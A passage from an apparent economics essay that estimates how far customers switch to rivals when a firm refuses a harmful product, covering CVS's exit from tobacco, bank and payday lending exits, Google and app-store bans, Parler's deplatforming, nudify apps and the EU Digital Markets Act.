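Phillips and colleagues tested the impulse explanation more directly. They compared how many cigarettes people smoked before and after the exit in metropolitan areas with different concentrations of CVS shops. They found no effect among 10,759 daily smokers. Among 3,055 people who smoked only on some days, those in the areas where CVS was strongest smoked about 29% fewer cigarettes on the days they smoked, relative to people in areas without a CVS. The same test with Rite Aid, which kept selling tobacco, showed no effect, as expected if CVS's exit caused the reduction. The main weakness is that the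 survey had only one round before the exit, so the researchers could not check whether smoking had been following the same trend across the areas.

The impulse explanation predicts this pattern, but occasional smokers account for few cigarettes. They averaged four on the days they smoked. Even if they had smoked every day, they would have smoked only about 7.5% of the sample's cigarettes, and a 29% cut in their smoking would have reduced the total by about 2%. Since they didn't smoke every day, the real reduction must be smaller, and it applies only where CVS had the most shops.

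The least favourable evidence comes from the online appendix to *What Happens When a Retailer Drops a Product Category?*, by the marketing researchers Goli and Chintagunta (2021), who also tracked household purchases. They call the company only "EC", but its dates match CVS's. After EC stopped selling cigarettes, affected smokers made fewer trips to buy them but stocked up elsewhere, so the total they bought stayed roughly the same.

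Together, these studies make it likely that rivals picked up most of CVS's cigarette sales, perhaps three quarters or more, and that the purchases that stopped altogether were mainly by occasional smokers. This was still a gain for health, but a much smaller one than CVS announced.

### What the exit cost CVS

CVS lost more than its $2 billion a year in tobacco sales, because smokers buy other things when they come in for cigarettes. Fox News reported that general merchandise sales at established stores were 7.8% lower in the second quarter of 2015 than a year earlier. Goli and Chintagunta estimate that affected smokers spent about 13% less at the chain on products other than tobacco. Some nonsmokers came more often, but not enough to make up for the loss. *Unhealthy Sales*, a summary from the Foster School of Business at Goli's university, puts the overall loss at up to 4% of gross store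 sales.

CVS could afford this because most of its revenue came from elsewhere. It was the second-largest US pharmacy benefits manager, a business that runs prescription drug plans for employers and insurers. These clients pay for the illnesses that smoking causes, and CVS wanted them to see it as a healthcare company. Chief executive Larry Merlo said the exit aligned CVS better with "patients, payors and providers", Sustainable Brands reported in *CVS Health Hits Record Sales After Knocking Out Tobacco*. The benefits business raised earnings the following year despite the lost tobacco revenue, according to AJMC, a managed care journal. Nobody has shown how many contracts the exit won, if any. CVS's shares fell by less than 1% on the day of the announcement.

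### Whether rivals and legislators followed

The same decision would have cost more for a chain that earned most of its money from its shops, and the largest rivals, Walgreens and Rite Aid, kept selling cigarettes. In 2019 they raised their minimum age for buyers from 18 to 21, but only after the Food and Drug Administration had named them among 15 big retailers that sold to minors, Wahba reported. Walgreens kept selling tobacco even though 73% of the 571 Walgreens shoppers in an online survey wanted it to stop, according to the anti-tobacco group Truth Initiative (2019).

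Gordon and colleagues found that, in January 2026, 73% of Walgreens' pharmacies in California still had a licence to sell tobacco. Under its new private equity owner, the chain had also decided to bring back e-cigarettes, which it had dropped in 2019. Rite Aid had stopped selling tobacco only because it went bankrupt and closed all its shops. None of Walmart's 273 pharmacies in the state had a licence, and only five of Costco's 134 did, but this was more than eleven years after CVS stopped selling tobacco, and little evidence links the two. Raley's was the only other sizeable chain in California to stop after health groups and others urged retailers to follow CVS.

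Target stopped selling cigarettes in 1996. According to NACS, the company said they took too much labour to sell, so its exit doesn't count as restraint.

Laws against selling tobacco in pharmacies did spread, but they started before CVS acted. San Francisco passed its ban in 2008, six years earlier, and Boston and other towns in Massachusetts and California followed. Before its own exit, CVS sponsored a study of the bans in San Francisco and Boston. The study found 13% fewer cigarette buyers among the households it covered, the Colorado Health Institute reported. That drop is surprisingly large, given that pharmacies sold less than 5% of the country's cigarettes.

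More than 250 municipalities now have such bans, as do three states: Massachusetts since 2018, New York since 2020 and Maine since 2025. CVS may have helped by showing that a large chain could survive without tobacco, but the bans were already spreading, and no study separates CVS's influence from that trend. Pharmacies have a reason to resist the bans. Goli and Chintagunta found that local bans in Massachusetts cost the affected drugstores 2.5% of their revenue from other goods, although Gordon and colleagues, who support a ban in California, write that there is no evidence such laws hurt business.

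California's bill would stop drugstores and supermarkets with a pharmacy from selling tobacco. Its author had a committee hearing on it cancelled in June 2026, according to CalMatters' bill tracker, *AB 957* (2025). Walgreens runs half of the pharmacies that would be affected.

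## When customers switch lenders: payday loans

CVS's exit stopped some cigarette purchases because some people buy cigarettes only when they see them, but few people take out a payday loan just because they see a lender. Someone whose rent is due on Friday still needs the money if one lender closes, so rivals should pick up a larger share of a lender's lost business than of a pharmacy's lost cigarette sales.

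An American payday loan is usually for $100 to $500 and due on the borrower's next payday. The borrower gives the lender a post-dated cheque or permission to debit a bank account. *Consumer Borrowing After Payday Loan Bans* (Bhutta, Goldin and Homonoff, 2016) reports a typical fee of $15 per $100 for two weeks, so someone who borrows $300 owes $345 at the end. A year has about 26 two-week periods, which makes the annual rate 391%.

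Many borrowers can't pay the $345 when it is due, so they pay the $45 fee and keep the loan for another two weeks (a rollover), or they repay it and soon borrow again. The average customer is in debt for five months. Over 22 weeks, the fees on a $300 loan come to $495, and the borrower still owes the $300.

Repeat borrowing weakens the argument that urgent need makes diversion high. When a borrower rolls over a loan, the lender makes another sale but the borrower gets no new cash. *Are High-Interest Loans Predatory?* (Allcott, Kim and colleagues, 2020) reports that more than 80% of payday loans in 2011 and 2012 were followed by another loan within 30 days. If a lender leaves the market and gives its customers time to repay, some of the demand for these repeat loans may disappear.

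### The banks that stopped in 2014

Several large American banks used to sell a similar loan, the deposit advance. They typically lent up to $500 to customers with regular wages or benefits, charged at most $10 per $100, and took repayment automatically from the next deposit.

Regulators caused most of the exits. In November 2013 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation told the banks they supervised to check more carefully whether customers could repay, and to discourage repeated borrowing. The guidance didn't forbid deposit advances, but these banks stopped offering them. U.S. Bank (2014) said it was ending its product "to align with final regulatory guidance". Wells Fargo left at the same time and expected no material effect on its earnings, according to American Banker's *Wells, U.S. Bank, Fifth Third to Exit Deposit Advance Business*.

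Fifth Third comes closer to unilateral restraint. New Hampshire Public Radio (2014) reported that the guidance didn't apply to the bank because the Federal Reserve supervised it. A bank official had said it would keep offering the loans, according to the Consumer Federation of America (2014), but in January 2014 it announced that it would phase them out. However, the Federal Reserve had already warned banks about the risks of these loans, so Fifth Third had reason to fear stricter rules.

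The banks' exits are still a useful test of where customers go, because the guidance left payday lenders free to take their customers. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal agency, obtained data on 14.2 million accounts at banks that had stopped offering deposit advances. Its *Supplemental findings on payday, payday installment, and vehicle title loans* (2016) compares the 8% of account holders who had used them with those who could have but hadn't, over 25 months from 2013 to 2015.

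Former users didn't turn to overdrafts instead. By the end of the study, both groups were overdrawing their accounts about 30% less often than at the start. At the two banks that could identify payments to probable payday lenders, those payments grew no faster among former users than among other customers. In the first two months, however, former users spent 15% more days with a negative balance than at the start, and the banks closed slightly over 1% of their accounts and wrote off the debts. Both figures later fell.

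These results suggest a low diversion ratio, but the data miss several places where customers could have borrowed instead. Payday shops usually collect repayments in cash, so the bank records mainly capture online lenders, and they don't include loans from pawnshops or relatives. But a large move to online lenders would have appeared in the records. Nearly half of the former users had taken advances in at least three quarters of the months in the first period. If half of these heavy users had switched to online payday lenders, the share of former users paying such lenders could have tripled from about 11%.

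The comparison group is also a poor match. Before the exits, users of deposit advances overdrew their accounts more than five times as often as other customers, so the two groups' finances might have changed differently in those two years even if the banks had kept lending.

The advances may have created some of the need they met, which would help explain the lack of diversion. A customer who borrowed $300 lost $330 from her next wages, which could leave her short again. The heaviest users of advances also overdrew most often, and Financial Health Network's *The Ends of the Month* calls the two products "hardly pure substitutes". When the banks left, some let customers repay their last advance in instalments without further charges. That gave borrowers a way out of the cycle that they wouldn't have had if the full amount had been due at once.

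### What happens when a state bans the loans

A state ban closes every licensed payday lender at once, which no single lender can do. But Google's ban on payday advertising and app stores' limits on loan apps affect many lenders together.

Bhutta and colleagues studied Arizona, Montana and New Hampshire, where payday loans became subject to a 36% cap on annual rates in 2009 or 2010. At that rate, a lender can charge only about $1.40 per $100 for two weeks. The researchers used a national survey that asked around 45,000 households about their borrowing in January 2009 and a similar number in June 2011. They compared the change in borrowing in these three states with the change in states whose rules stayed the same, adjusting for household characteristics and local economic conditions.

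The share of households that had used a payday loan in the past year fell by 2.8 percentage points, or 88%. The survey asked about payday loans in general, so if many households had switched to online payday lenders, they should still have reported using payday loans. The share that had used a pawnshop rose by 1.6 points. A pawnshop lends against an item such as jewellery and keeps it if the customer doesn't repay. The figures imply about 57 households started using pawnshops for every 100 that stopped using payday loans.

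The share of households using at least one of three services (payday lenders, pawnshops and rent-to-own stores, which supply goods on credit) hardly changed. Some households had used more than one of these services before the bans, so they lost one source of credit and still counted as users. The steady share therefore doesn't necessarily mean full diversion. In the whole sample, the shares for the three services added up to 6.7%, but only 5.7% of households had used any of them. This overlap could explain most of the gap between 57 and 100.

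The diversion was probably much smaller in dollars. The average pawn loan is about $100, against $375 for a payday loan. If each household took one average loan of either type, pawnshops replaced only about 15% of the lost lending. A $375 payday loan costs about $112 over four weeks and a $100 pawn loan about $20 over a month, so the new pawnshop customers would pay roughly a tenth of the fees that payday lenders lost. This leaves out the items that customers forfeit, which are usually worth much more than the loan. The survey also didn't record how often people borrowed, so the true figure could be quite different.

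Bhutta and colleagues found no shift to credit cards, but they found that banks closed more accounts against customers' wishes, which usually happens after too many overdrafts or bounced cheques. That result was only weakly significant and had faded by the 2013 survey. Without Arizona, by far the largest of the three states, the study's main estimated effects were statistically indistinguishable from zero.

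Studies of other restrictions disagree about whether they lead to more overdrafts. Jonathan Zinman compared Oregon with a neighbouring state after Oregon capped fees, and found that Oregon residents became about 30% less likely to use a payday loan but more likely to bounce cheques. Morgan, Strain and Seblani found that returned cheques and banks' income from overdraft fees rose after state bans. But another team found that Georgia's ban reduced forced account closures.

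*Payday borrowing and household outcomes* follows households that lost access to payday loans. On average they borrowed $109 a month less than comparable households. In states where payday lending was illegal, which made other lenders harder to find, the reduction was $136, and the affected households bounced 17% fewer cheques. These figures are better evidence about borrowers than banks' total overdraft income, which comes partly from people who never use payday loans. They also suggest that if only one lender left the market, borrowing would fall by less than it would under a ban, but still considerably.

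### Whether the loans harm borrowers

With cigarettes, nobody seriously disputes that each sale does harm. With payday loans, economists disagree even about that.

Some of the evidence against payday loans comes from comparing people in states that ban them who live at different distances from a state that allows them. Brian Melzer found that those with easier access to a lender had more trouble paying bills and more often put off medical care because of cost. Scott Carrell and Zinman found that Air Force members did their jobs better after a law restricted their access to the loans. *Payday borrowing and household outcomes* found that households that lost access in states with bans consumed 3% more, presumably in part because they no longer paid the fees.

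Other studies find benefits. *For Better and for Worse?* (Dobridge, 2016) found that access to payday loans helped households maintain spending after hurricanes and blizzards. Adair Morse's work suggests that people with access are less likely to lose their homes to foreclosure. These findings can all be true, because a loan that gets a family through the week after a storm can be ruinous for someone who rolls it over for five months. Most people seem to borrow for more ordinary reasons. In the survey that Bhutta and colleagues used, 44% of those who used payday loans, pawnshops or rent-to-own stores needed money for basic living expenses, and 13% for car or home repairs.

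Allcott and colleagues tested whether payday borrowers can predict their own repeat borrowing. They surveyed 1,205 people taking out payday loans at 41 shops in Indiana in early 2019. On average, borrowers put their chance of borrowing again within eight weeks at 70%. In a group that got no reward for avoiding loans, 74% did borrow again. The least experienced quarter underestimated their chances by 20 points, but the rest were right on average. A panel of 103 experts had expected a much larger error, of 30 points.

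This counts against the view that most borrowers fall into debt because they don't see it coming. But people can foresee a habit and still want to break it. The researchers offered a reward of $100 for avoiding payday loans for eight weeks, and measured how much guaranteed money borrowers would accept instead. Suppose a borrower thinks the reward would cut her chance of borrowing from 70% to 50%. She expects to win $50 on average, but she must sometimes give up a loan she would have wanted. If she has no trouble with self-control and doesn't mind risk, the offer is worth about $40 to her. Borrowers valued the reward 30% more than this kind of calculation implies, which suggests they wanted help to stop borrowing.

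The researchers then built these results into a model of borrowing. In the model, bans make borrowers worse off, while limits on repeat loans help them under some assumptions. The experiment is convincing, but the conclusion about bans depends more on the model, which assumes that borrowers' only mistakes are weak self-control and misjudging their future borrowing. The model also measures welfare by borrowers' own long-run preferences, whereas Melzer counted hardships such as missed bills.

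The answer can change whether a lender's exit increases or reduces harm. Suppose a bank lends $300 to each of 1,000 customers for a fee of $30, and payday lenders would charge them $45. The harm to a customer is the fee minus what the cash was worth to her. If the cash was worth more than the fee, the harm is negative and the loan helped her. The table shows how total harm changes if the bank stops lending.

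| Value of the cash to each customer | No customers go to payday lenders | Half do | All do |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | −$20,000 | −$2,500 | +$15,000 |
| $60 | +$30,000 | +$22,500 | +$15,000 |

CVS's exit was worthwhile because diversion was low. The bank should also hope that few customers find another lender if the loans are bad for them. But if the loans are good for them, low diversion is the worst result, and the bank should hope that they all find another lender, because each then loses only the extra $15.

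Since the same product helps some people and harms others, a bank could do better by limiting repeat loans than by ending the product. The OCC and the FDIC had asked for roughly that. But according to the CFPB, customers who borrowed in at least three quarters of the months studied took more than 70% of deposit advances, so the banks may have expected little profit without those customers.

### Offering a cheaper loan instead

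A lender that objects to payday loans can also enter the market and undercut them. Suppose it lends $300 for a $15 fee, and having the cash is worth only $10 to each borrower. The new loan then does $5 of harm, while a payday loan would do $35. Entry reduces total harm if more than one in seven of the new lender's customers would otherwise have taken a payday loan, even if the rest would not have borrowed at all.

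Credit unions, which are lenders owned by their members, have tried this with payday alternative loans. Federal rules cap the interest on these at 28% a year, or about $7 a month on $300 before any application fee. Pew Charitable Trusts' *Credit Union Small-Dollar Loan Volume Hit New High in 2022* (2023) puts lending in 2022 at $227 million, up 30% from the previous record in 2019. The payday industry is still far larger. Borrowers in Indiana alone took out $430 million of payday loans in 2017, and borrowers nationwide took out $35 billion from shops and websites in 2016.

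In September 2025, 467 federal credit unions reported offering the loans, and members owed $139 million on them, according to the NCUA, the agency that regulates these credit unions. That is only about one in six federal credit unions. The 28% cap depends on a temporary rule that the agency has to keep renewing. In early 2026, the agency renewed it for another 18 months, according to Reg Report's *18% loan rate ceiling remains in effect for federal credit unions* (2026). Without the renewal, the cap would have fallen to 15%.

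Large banks have returned to the market too. By early 2023, six of the eight banks with the most branches offered small loans to customers with low or no credit scores, up from none five years earlier, according to Pew Charitable Trusts' *Six of the Eight Largest Banks Now Offer Affordable Small Loans*. Pew calculated that these loans cost at least 15 times less than the average payday loan. Regulators again played a large part, by issuing guidance in May 2020 that encouraged such lending.

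Bank of America has since raised its fee. In May 2026, its *Balance Assist® can help with unexpected expenses* advertised loans of up to $500 for a flat $5, repaid over three months. By September, NerdWallet's *Bank of America Balance Assist* listed a $15 fee, a four-month term and a minimum loan of $300. Borrowing $300 for four months still costs a third of what a payday lender charges for two weeks.

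Not every payday borrower can get one of these bank loans. Bank of America requires an account open for at least a year, regular deposits and a credit check, and it allows no more than six loans a year. Other banks require customers to have held an account for between three months and a year, according to American Banker's *Banks now offer payday-loan alternatives. How many people use them?*. The article also describes a survey by the Online Lenders Alliance, a trade group for high-cost lenders, in which about 28% of the customers at four member companies had their main account at one of the six banks that offer cheaper loans. The group has an interest in showing that people still need its members. There is also no earlier survey to compare the figure with, so it can't show how many customers the banks have won.

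Speed may matter as much as price. Bhutta and colleagues looked at why people had chosen a payday loan over a bank loan, and more than half cited speed, ease, or a convenient location or opening hours. Another 21% said that banks didn't make such small loans, and only 16% said they didn't qualify for one. Bank of America now pays out within minutes of approval, so a customer who knows about its loan and meets the conditions has little reason to pay a payday lender's higher fee.

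Borrowers can also turn to earned-wage-access apps, which pay workers part of their wages before payday, often for a fee or a tip. In *Small-dollar loans are a winning proposition for banks and consumers*, Menon lists such services among the newer options for people who run short of money. Even a small charge can amount to a high annual rate. A worker who pays $5 to get $100 a week early pays about 260% a year. Because these apps make it easier to replace a lender that leaves, a bank that stopped making small loans in 2026 could see more of its customers borrow elsewhere than the banks did in 2014.

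## When the firm controls access to customers: app stores and advertising

A gatekeeper is a firm that controls how other sellers reach customers. Google, for example, makes no payday loans, but it can make every payday lender harder to find. A lender that stops making payday loans gives up only its own customers, who can go to another lender, but customers can't just switch sellers when a gatekeeper refuses a product, because it has refused the other sellers too.

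Suppose ten lenders each have 100 customers who use their apps. If one lender closes and 90 of its customers move to the other nine, the diversion ratio is 0.9 and ten people stop borrowing. If the app store bans all ten lenders, customers who want to keep borrowing have to find a lender's website, get the app from somewhere else or change phones. If 400 of the 1,000 do, the ratio is 0.4 and 600 people stop borrowing. But if the store removes only one lender, it achieves no more than if that lender had closed.

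### Ways round a gatekeeper

The easiest way around an app store is usually the web. Every smartphone has a browser, so customers can still reach any seller they know of or can search for. Web access raises the diversion ratio most for products that work as well on a web page as in an app, such as a loan application, and less for products that people install only because they came across them, as occasional smokers buy cigarettes they see at the till.

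Android phones also let people install an app directly from its maker's website. This takes more steps, so it mainly serves customers who already know what they want. They lose whatever checks the store would have made, so harm per sale may rise.

A rival store is more convenient, and if customers already have one on their phones and it accepts the product, the diversion ratio can be nearly as high as when a single seller leaves the market. For many years, iPhone owners had no rival store. Apple has controlled which apps they could download since it opened its App Store in 2008, according to the Irish broadcaster RTÉ, so when it refused an app, they could only use the web or switch phones.

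Sellers can also disguise a banned product and stay in the store. If the disguise works, customers don't have to go anywhere else and the ban has little effect.

### Payday loans on Google and in the app stores

In May 2016 Google announced in *An update to our AdWords policy on lending products* that it would stop accepting advertisements for payday loans. From 13 July it banned ads for loans due within 60 days and, in the United States, also for loans with an annual rate of 36% or more. The typical two-week payday loan, with an annual rate of 391%, was banned on both grounds. Outside the United States, lenders could still advertise loans of 61 days or more at any rate.

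Fortune (2016) reported that Facebook already banned payday loan advertisements but many other large sites did not, so lenders could advertise there instead. Lenders could also still appear in Google's ordinary search results, which Google's ban did not cover. The mathematician Cathy O'Neil welcomed the ban on her blog mathbabe, in *Google to stop showing Payday ads* (2016), but doubted that it would work against lead aggregators, which collect borrowers' details and sell them to lenders. This was a serious gap because these companies had used online advertisements to find borrowers in states that banned or restricted payday loans.

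An executive at LendUp, an online lender, predicted in Fortune that the ban would shift competition to unpaid search results, "where safer alternatives with quality content can shine". His company stood to gain from this. But a lender can rank highly because it is good at search optimisation, whether or not its loans are safe, so the ban could have moved borrowers towards either safer or riskier loans.

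Google extended the 36% limit to apps in its Play Store in August 2019, again only in the United States, according to TechRadar's *Google Play Store clamps down on payday loan apps*. Google's current policy also covers apps that refer customers to other lenders, which closes the gap O'Neil had worried about, at least for apps. Apple's App Review Guidelines later set the same ceiling and barred loans that borrowers must repay in full within 60 days.

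Some lenders said the Play Store rule would force them to cut their rates or leave the business, PYMNTS reported. If they did cut their rates, the gatekeeper made the remaining loans less harmful, which a single lender cannot do by leaving the market. But companies often exaggerate what a rule will cost them, and these lenders could still reach borrowers through their websites. Zorbas Media noted at the time that Android users could also get the apps from other stores.

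The bans in Arizona, Montana and New Hampshire cut the share of households using payday loans by 88%, which is a rough upper limit on what Google could have achieved. Google's rules left the shops open and the loans legal, so they must have reduced borrowing by less, perhaps much less.

A gatekeeper also chooses where its rules apply. Android Authority (2020) criticised Google for leaving borrowers outside the United States unprotected. In India, users and government agencies later flagged hundreds of loan apps to the company. Google removed several and gave the makers of others five days to prove they complied with local law, according to Android Central's *Google cracks down on payday loan apps in India*.

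### Where Parler's users went

In the days after a crowd attacked the US Capitol on 6 January 2021, Google and Apple removed Parler's app from their stores. Parler was a social network associated with conspiracy theorists and the far right, and had about 2.3 million daily users. People could still use its website until 11 January, when Amazon, which rents out the computers on which many other companies run their websites, stopped hosting it. Parler stayed offline until 25 February.

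Horta Ribeiro, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2023), in *Deplatforming did not decrease Parler users' activity on fringe social media*, tracked where Parler's users went. They used data from Nielsen, a market research company that pays people to let it record what they do online. Its two panels covered 76,677 people on desktop computers and 36,028 on phones. The researchers looked at visits to Parler and ten other "fringe" platforms with loose moderation, including Gab, Rumble, Telegram and 4chan.

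Total use of these platforms rose while Parler was down. The increase could have happened without Amazon's decision, because the attack drew attention to all of them. The researchers therefore used difference-in-differences, the same method as in the paint stripper example. They matched 344 people who had spent more than three minutes on Parler in December 2020 with 652 similar people who had spent that long on other fringe platforms but not on Parler. They compared how each group's chance of visiting on a given day changed after the shutdown.

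| Change in the chance of a daily visit, in percentage points (95% confidence interval) | Desktop | Phone |
|---|---|---|
| Parler | −7.4 (−10.4 to −4.4) | −17.6 (−21.7 to −13.5) |
| Other fringe platforms | +10.9 (5.8 to 15.9) | +15.9 (10.2 to 21.7) |

Dividing the gain by the loss gives a diversion ratio of about 0.9 on phones and 1.5 on desktops. A ratio above 1 would mean that the other platforms gained more daily visits than Parler lost. Both figures are rough, partly because someone who visits Gab and Rumble on the same day counts only once. Even treating the loss on phones as exact, the interval for the gain gives a ratio anywhere from 0.58 to 1.23. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues found no significant change in visits to all fringe platforms together, but they studied so few people that they could have missed a moderate fall.

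The choice of comparison group may also have inflated the gain. Its members qualified by using other fringe platforms in December, and some would have lost interest by January whatever happened to Parler. Parler's users qualified by using Parler, so their use of the other platforms was less likely to fall. Some of the apparent gain may therefore be a decline in the comparison group. The same problem exaggerates the loss on Parler, so it should distort the total less than it distorts either the gain or the loss. The researchers also matched the groups on earlier activity and ran placebo tests, which makes a large error less likely.

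Amazon could shut Parler down, but Gab, Rumble and other platforms were still free and easy to reach, so Amazon's refusal to host Parler worked much like one seller leaving the market. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues suggest acting against several fringe platforms at once, which would be closer to an app store banning all ten lenders.

The study measured visits, so it doesn't show whether people saw worse material on the platforms they moved to. *The systemic impact of deplatforming on social media* cites an earlier analysis in which people banned from Twitter and Reddit became more active on Gab and posted more toxic content there. If Parler's users reacted the same way, a diversion ratio of 0.9 could mean that total harm rose.

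Removing individuals seems to work better. *Deplatforming Norm-Violating Influencers on Social Media Reduces Overall Online Attention Toward Them* (2024) found that banned influencers received less attention across the internet, not just on the platform that removed them. An influencer is harder to replace than a website, because followers who want that particular person have to find out where he went. But the study measures attention to the banned influencers, and some of their followers may have switched to someone similar.

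A platform can also stay open with stricter rules. *Impact of Stricter Content Moderation on Parler's Users' Discourse* (2023) found that existing users' posts became less toxic after Parler tightened its guidelines. Links to conspiracy and pseudoscience sites also fell, though links to other questionable sources rose. Some users moved to other fringe platforms, but those who stayed behaved better on most measures. A gatekeeper can encourage stricter rules by making access conditional on safeguards instead of refusing it outright.

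### Nudify apps

A gatekeeper's rule can reduce harm only if the gatekeeper enforces it. "Nudify" apps use AI to turn a photo of a clothed person into a fake nude, usually without consent. Google Play bans apps that "claim to undress people or see through clothing", even as a joke. Apple's rules prohibit "overtly sexual or pornographic material".

Both stores nevertheless carried dozens of such apps in January 2026, when the Tech Transparency Project, a research group that investigates large technology companies, published *Nudify Apps Widely Available in Apple and Google App Stores*. Its staff searched the stores for terms like "nudify" and "undress" and tested the apps they found on AI-generated pictures of women. They identified 55 apps on Google Play and 47 on the App Store that could show the women naked or in bikinis or other minimal clothing. After the group sent its findings to the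 companies, Google removed 31 of the apps and Apple removed 27, a little over half in each case.

Three months later, the Tech Transparency Project tested the top ten results for seven search terms and reported its findings in *Apple and Google Are Steering Users to Nudify Apps*. About 40% of the apps could digitally undress women (20 of 49 on Google Play and 18 of 46 on the App Store). Both companies had also sold ads for nudify apps that appeared in the search results, and their autocomplete suggested searches that led to more of these apps. This time Google removed seven apps and Apple removed 15.

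By October both stores had blocked searches for "nudify", "undress", "deepnude" and "deepfake". But Tech Transparency Project's *How Apple and Google Make It Easy for Kids to Access Nudify* (2026) reported that test accounts for a 13-year-old boy could still get 135 of the apps by searching for phrases such as "face swap". Apps that Apple and Google had removed also kept working on phones that already had them.

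The October investigation used twice as many search terms as the one in April and looked further down the results, so finding far more apps doesn't prove that the problem grew. It also counted apps that could only add bikinis or lingerie, as EconoTimes' *Teen Test Accounts Reached 135 Sexualized Image Apps on Apple, Google Stores* (2026) notes. The group's figure of 5.5 billion downloads is a poor measure of abuse, since many of the apps are general photo and video editors whose users may never undress anyone.

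A general-purpose editing app is difficult to police because people can use the same function for innocent or abusive purposes. According to Indicator, researchers at Cornell and Georgetown tested 155 face-swapping apps and found that 109 could produce fake nudes of people who had not consented. Instead of removing such apps, a store could require them to block nudity, which some developers have shown is possible. DreamFace and RemakeFace both produced nudes when the Tech Transparency Project tested them in January, but when it tested them again in April, they produced nothing more revealing than a bikini.

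Other developers hid what their apps did. Gangwar (2026), in *Nudify apps are hiding in plain sight on the Apple App Store*, describes apps that looked like pet-photo editors or language tutors. Each app contacted a server that unlocked a hidden nudify tool for some users, including people who arrived through an explicit advertisement on Meta's platforms. A reviewer who opened the app from the store would see only the pet-photo editor or language tutor.

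The research group AI Forensics traced 444 related apps, though not all were available at the same time. The Taiwanese journalist 林 (2026) reports in *日常AI工具暗藏性深偽功能 研究揭廣告與商店審核漏洞* that 27 of them were on Google Play and 21 on the App Store on 11 September. Apple removed 19 apps after reporters supplied the web addresses, and Google had removed most of the network before they asked. Meta said it had blocked 209 of the apps from advertising. Blocking the advertisements may have done more than removing the apps, because the advertisements brought in the customers the hidden tool was meant for.

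Apple said that the apps had followed its rules when it reviewed them and that the developers changed the content afterwards. This is a fair defence for the disguised apps, but it doesn't explain the ones that anyone could find in January by searching the store for "nudify".

Money doesn't fully explain it either. The apps in the January report had earned $117 million, and the stores take up to 30% of what customers pay inside apps. The two companies together had therefore received at most about $35 million, which is very little for firms of their size. They may have put too little effort into looking for such apps. In 2024 Apple removed three similar apps only after 404 Media sent it links.

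Each round of removals left dozens of other apps in the same stores, often in the same search results. A customer whose app disappeared could find another within a minute, so the diversion ratio was probably close to 1. To lower that ratio, a store has to remove nearly all apps of this kind and keep new ones from replacing them.

### When the law lets in a rival store

Competition law can take away a gatekeeper's power to refuse. The European Union's Digital Markets Act, adopted in 2022, requires Apple to allow other app stores on its phones. Since 2024, developers in the EU have been able to sell iPhone apps through those stores or from their own websites, according to Apple's *Changes for apps in the European Union*.

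Apple had always refused pornography apps. In 2010 Steve Jobs, then its chief executive, called keeping pornography off the iPhone a "moral responsibility", according to RTÉ. On 3 February 2025 a rival store, AltStore PAL, began to distribute Hot Tub, an app for browsing pornography. AltStore PAL advertised it as the first pornography app Apple had approved, though Apple had only checked it for malware. According to Mobile World Live, Apple runs this check, called notarisation, on apps in rival stores too, but can't use the check to reject an app because it dislikes the content.

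Apple said it would never offer the porn app Hot Tub in its own store and that the European Commission had forced it to let others do so. Domus' *Apple has “approved” a porn app for the iPhone, sort of* (2025) has the fullest version of the statement. Apple had raised the matter with the Commission in December, according to MacRumors' *Apple Says It Doesn't Approve of EU Porn App* (2025), but the Commission had not stopped the app.

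Apple's statement also named the games company Epic, which runs another rival store. Epic replied that it didn't offer Hot Tub or any other pornography app, although it had given AltStore a grant that helped it distribute apps for free. So at least two of the stores open to European iPhone owners refused the product. But a customer needs only one store to accept it, which becomes more likely as more stores open.

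Hot Tub probably changed little. Anyone with an iPhone could already watch pornography in the browser, so Apple's ban had mostly affected how people reached it. The app may matter more for children if parental controls that block websites don't cover it. The law would make a bigger difference for a product that works badly on the web, because customers had no good alternative when Apple refused to allow it.

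### Apple's case and its critics

Apple (2025) asked the Commission to repeal the Act and replace it. It argues that customers now face several stores with different review standards and are more likely to encounter fake banking apps that steal passwords and malware disguised as games. In a statement quoted by PPC Land, it also points out that pornography apps are available on the iPhone for the first time. The risk is real, since a store that competes for developers has a reason to review their apps less strictly. But Apple is not a neutral source, and the nudify apps show that a single store with strict rules can also let many harmful apps through.

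Critics reply that the control Apple defends as protection also serves its business. ARTICLE 19, which campaigns for free expression, argues in its *Complaint against Apple Digital Markets Act* (2025) that Apple's restrictions on other apps and stores harm both developers and users. In its response, *The Digital Markets Act is good for European consumers* (2025), the European consumer organisation BEUC defends the Act as a way to curb the power of large technology companies and give people more choice. When Apple introduced new terms in the EU, the European Publishers Council objected to a 15% fee on sales that publishers make by directing readers to offers outside the store, a fee that has no obvious role in protecting users from pornography or malware.

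Google gave up advertising income when it turned payday lenders away, and Apple forgoes its commission on every pornography app it rejects, so these decisions look like restraint. Keeping rival stores off the iPhone, by contrast, costs Apple nothing and protects its commission on the apps it accepts. The Digital Markets Act targets the exclusion of rival stores, but it also makes Apple's rejections less effective, because Apple's standards no longer apply to the whole phone.

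Critics also object that nobody elected the gatekeeper. When Google banned high-cost loan apps, the head of the Online Lenders Alliance complained that the ban was hurting "legitimate operators" whose loans were legal. A lender that dislikes a state's rate cap can lobby the legislature or go to court, but has much less recourse against a company's policy. Gatekeepers can also be inconsistent. Bonifield (2026) reports criticism that the app stores quickly removed ICEBlock, an app for reporting sightings of US immigration agents, but kept the social network X and its chatbot Grok while people were using Grok to undress women in photographs.

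A law against the harmful product itself would answer both objections, because legislators would make the decision and every store would have to follow it. California has moved in this direction with nudify apps. It prohibits knowingly facilitating or recklessly aiding the creation of fake pornography of people who have not consented, and a state law passed in 2025 lets victims sue intermediaries (InternetUA, *Apple та Google мають видаляти додатки для оголення зображень людей*, 2026). In July 2026 San Francisco's city attorney relied on these rules in cease-and-desist letters to Apple and Google about 13 apps (Tate, *Apple and Google ordered by San Francisco attorney to take action*, 2026). Apple removed three of the apps and began closing their developers' accounts.

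## When sellers act before regulators: dietary supplements and e-cigarettes

A firm that expects a law against one of its products can withdraw the product early. It may hope that legislators will then not pass the law, or it may want the law to pass so that its rivals have to stop selling the product too. Economists have a theory for each motive, and the theories differ on whether one firm's restraint makes regulation more or less likely.

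### Preventing a law or wanting one

*Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) models firms that want to prevent a law. Consumers can get a law passed, but campaigning for it is costly. Firms can deter the campaign by making enough voluntary concessions that the law would bring consumers less additional benefit than the campaign would cost them.

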